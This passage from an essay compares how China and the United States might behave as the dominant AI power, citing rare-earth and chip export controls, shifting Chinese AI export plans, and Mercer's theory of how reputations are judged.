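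American officials would face the same questions if China took the lead in AI. Chinese open-weight models are weak evidence of how China would act in that position, because most of their developers were behind when they released them. China's conduct in a field it already dominates is better evidence.

China supplied the world with cheap rare earths for decades, but its 2025 export controls hurt European manufacturers as well as American ones. Similarly, the United States traded chips normally until relations with China worsened, then restricted exports in ways that also hurt third parties. China could justify its controls by citing fear of American tariffs and controls, just as the United States cites fear of the Chinese military.

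China's ability to keep a promise is also doubtful. No independent court or legislature could hold the Communist Party to its word, although China has no elections that could bring in a government with the opposite policy. Beijing's plans for controlling exports of AI models also changed within months in 2026. China has promised easier access to members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, which does not include the United States. American officials could not assume that their country would be included in China's plans, just as Chinese officials cannot assume that theirs would be included in American plans.

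There is more evidence about how the United States would act as a dominant power than about how China would. The United States has already been one, and its record includes both the McMahon Act and the Marshall Plan. Modern China has never had a comparable lead over every other country, so observers should stay closer to their initial estimate of what it would do. Mercer's theory suggests that Americans will nevertheless feel sure of what China would do, and will attribute its open models to commercial need and its mineral controls to its character.
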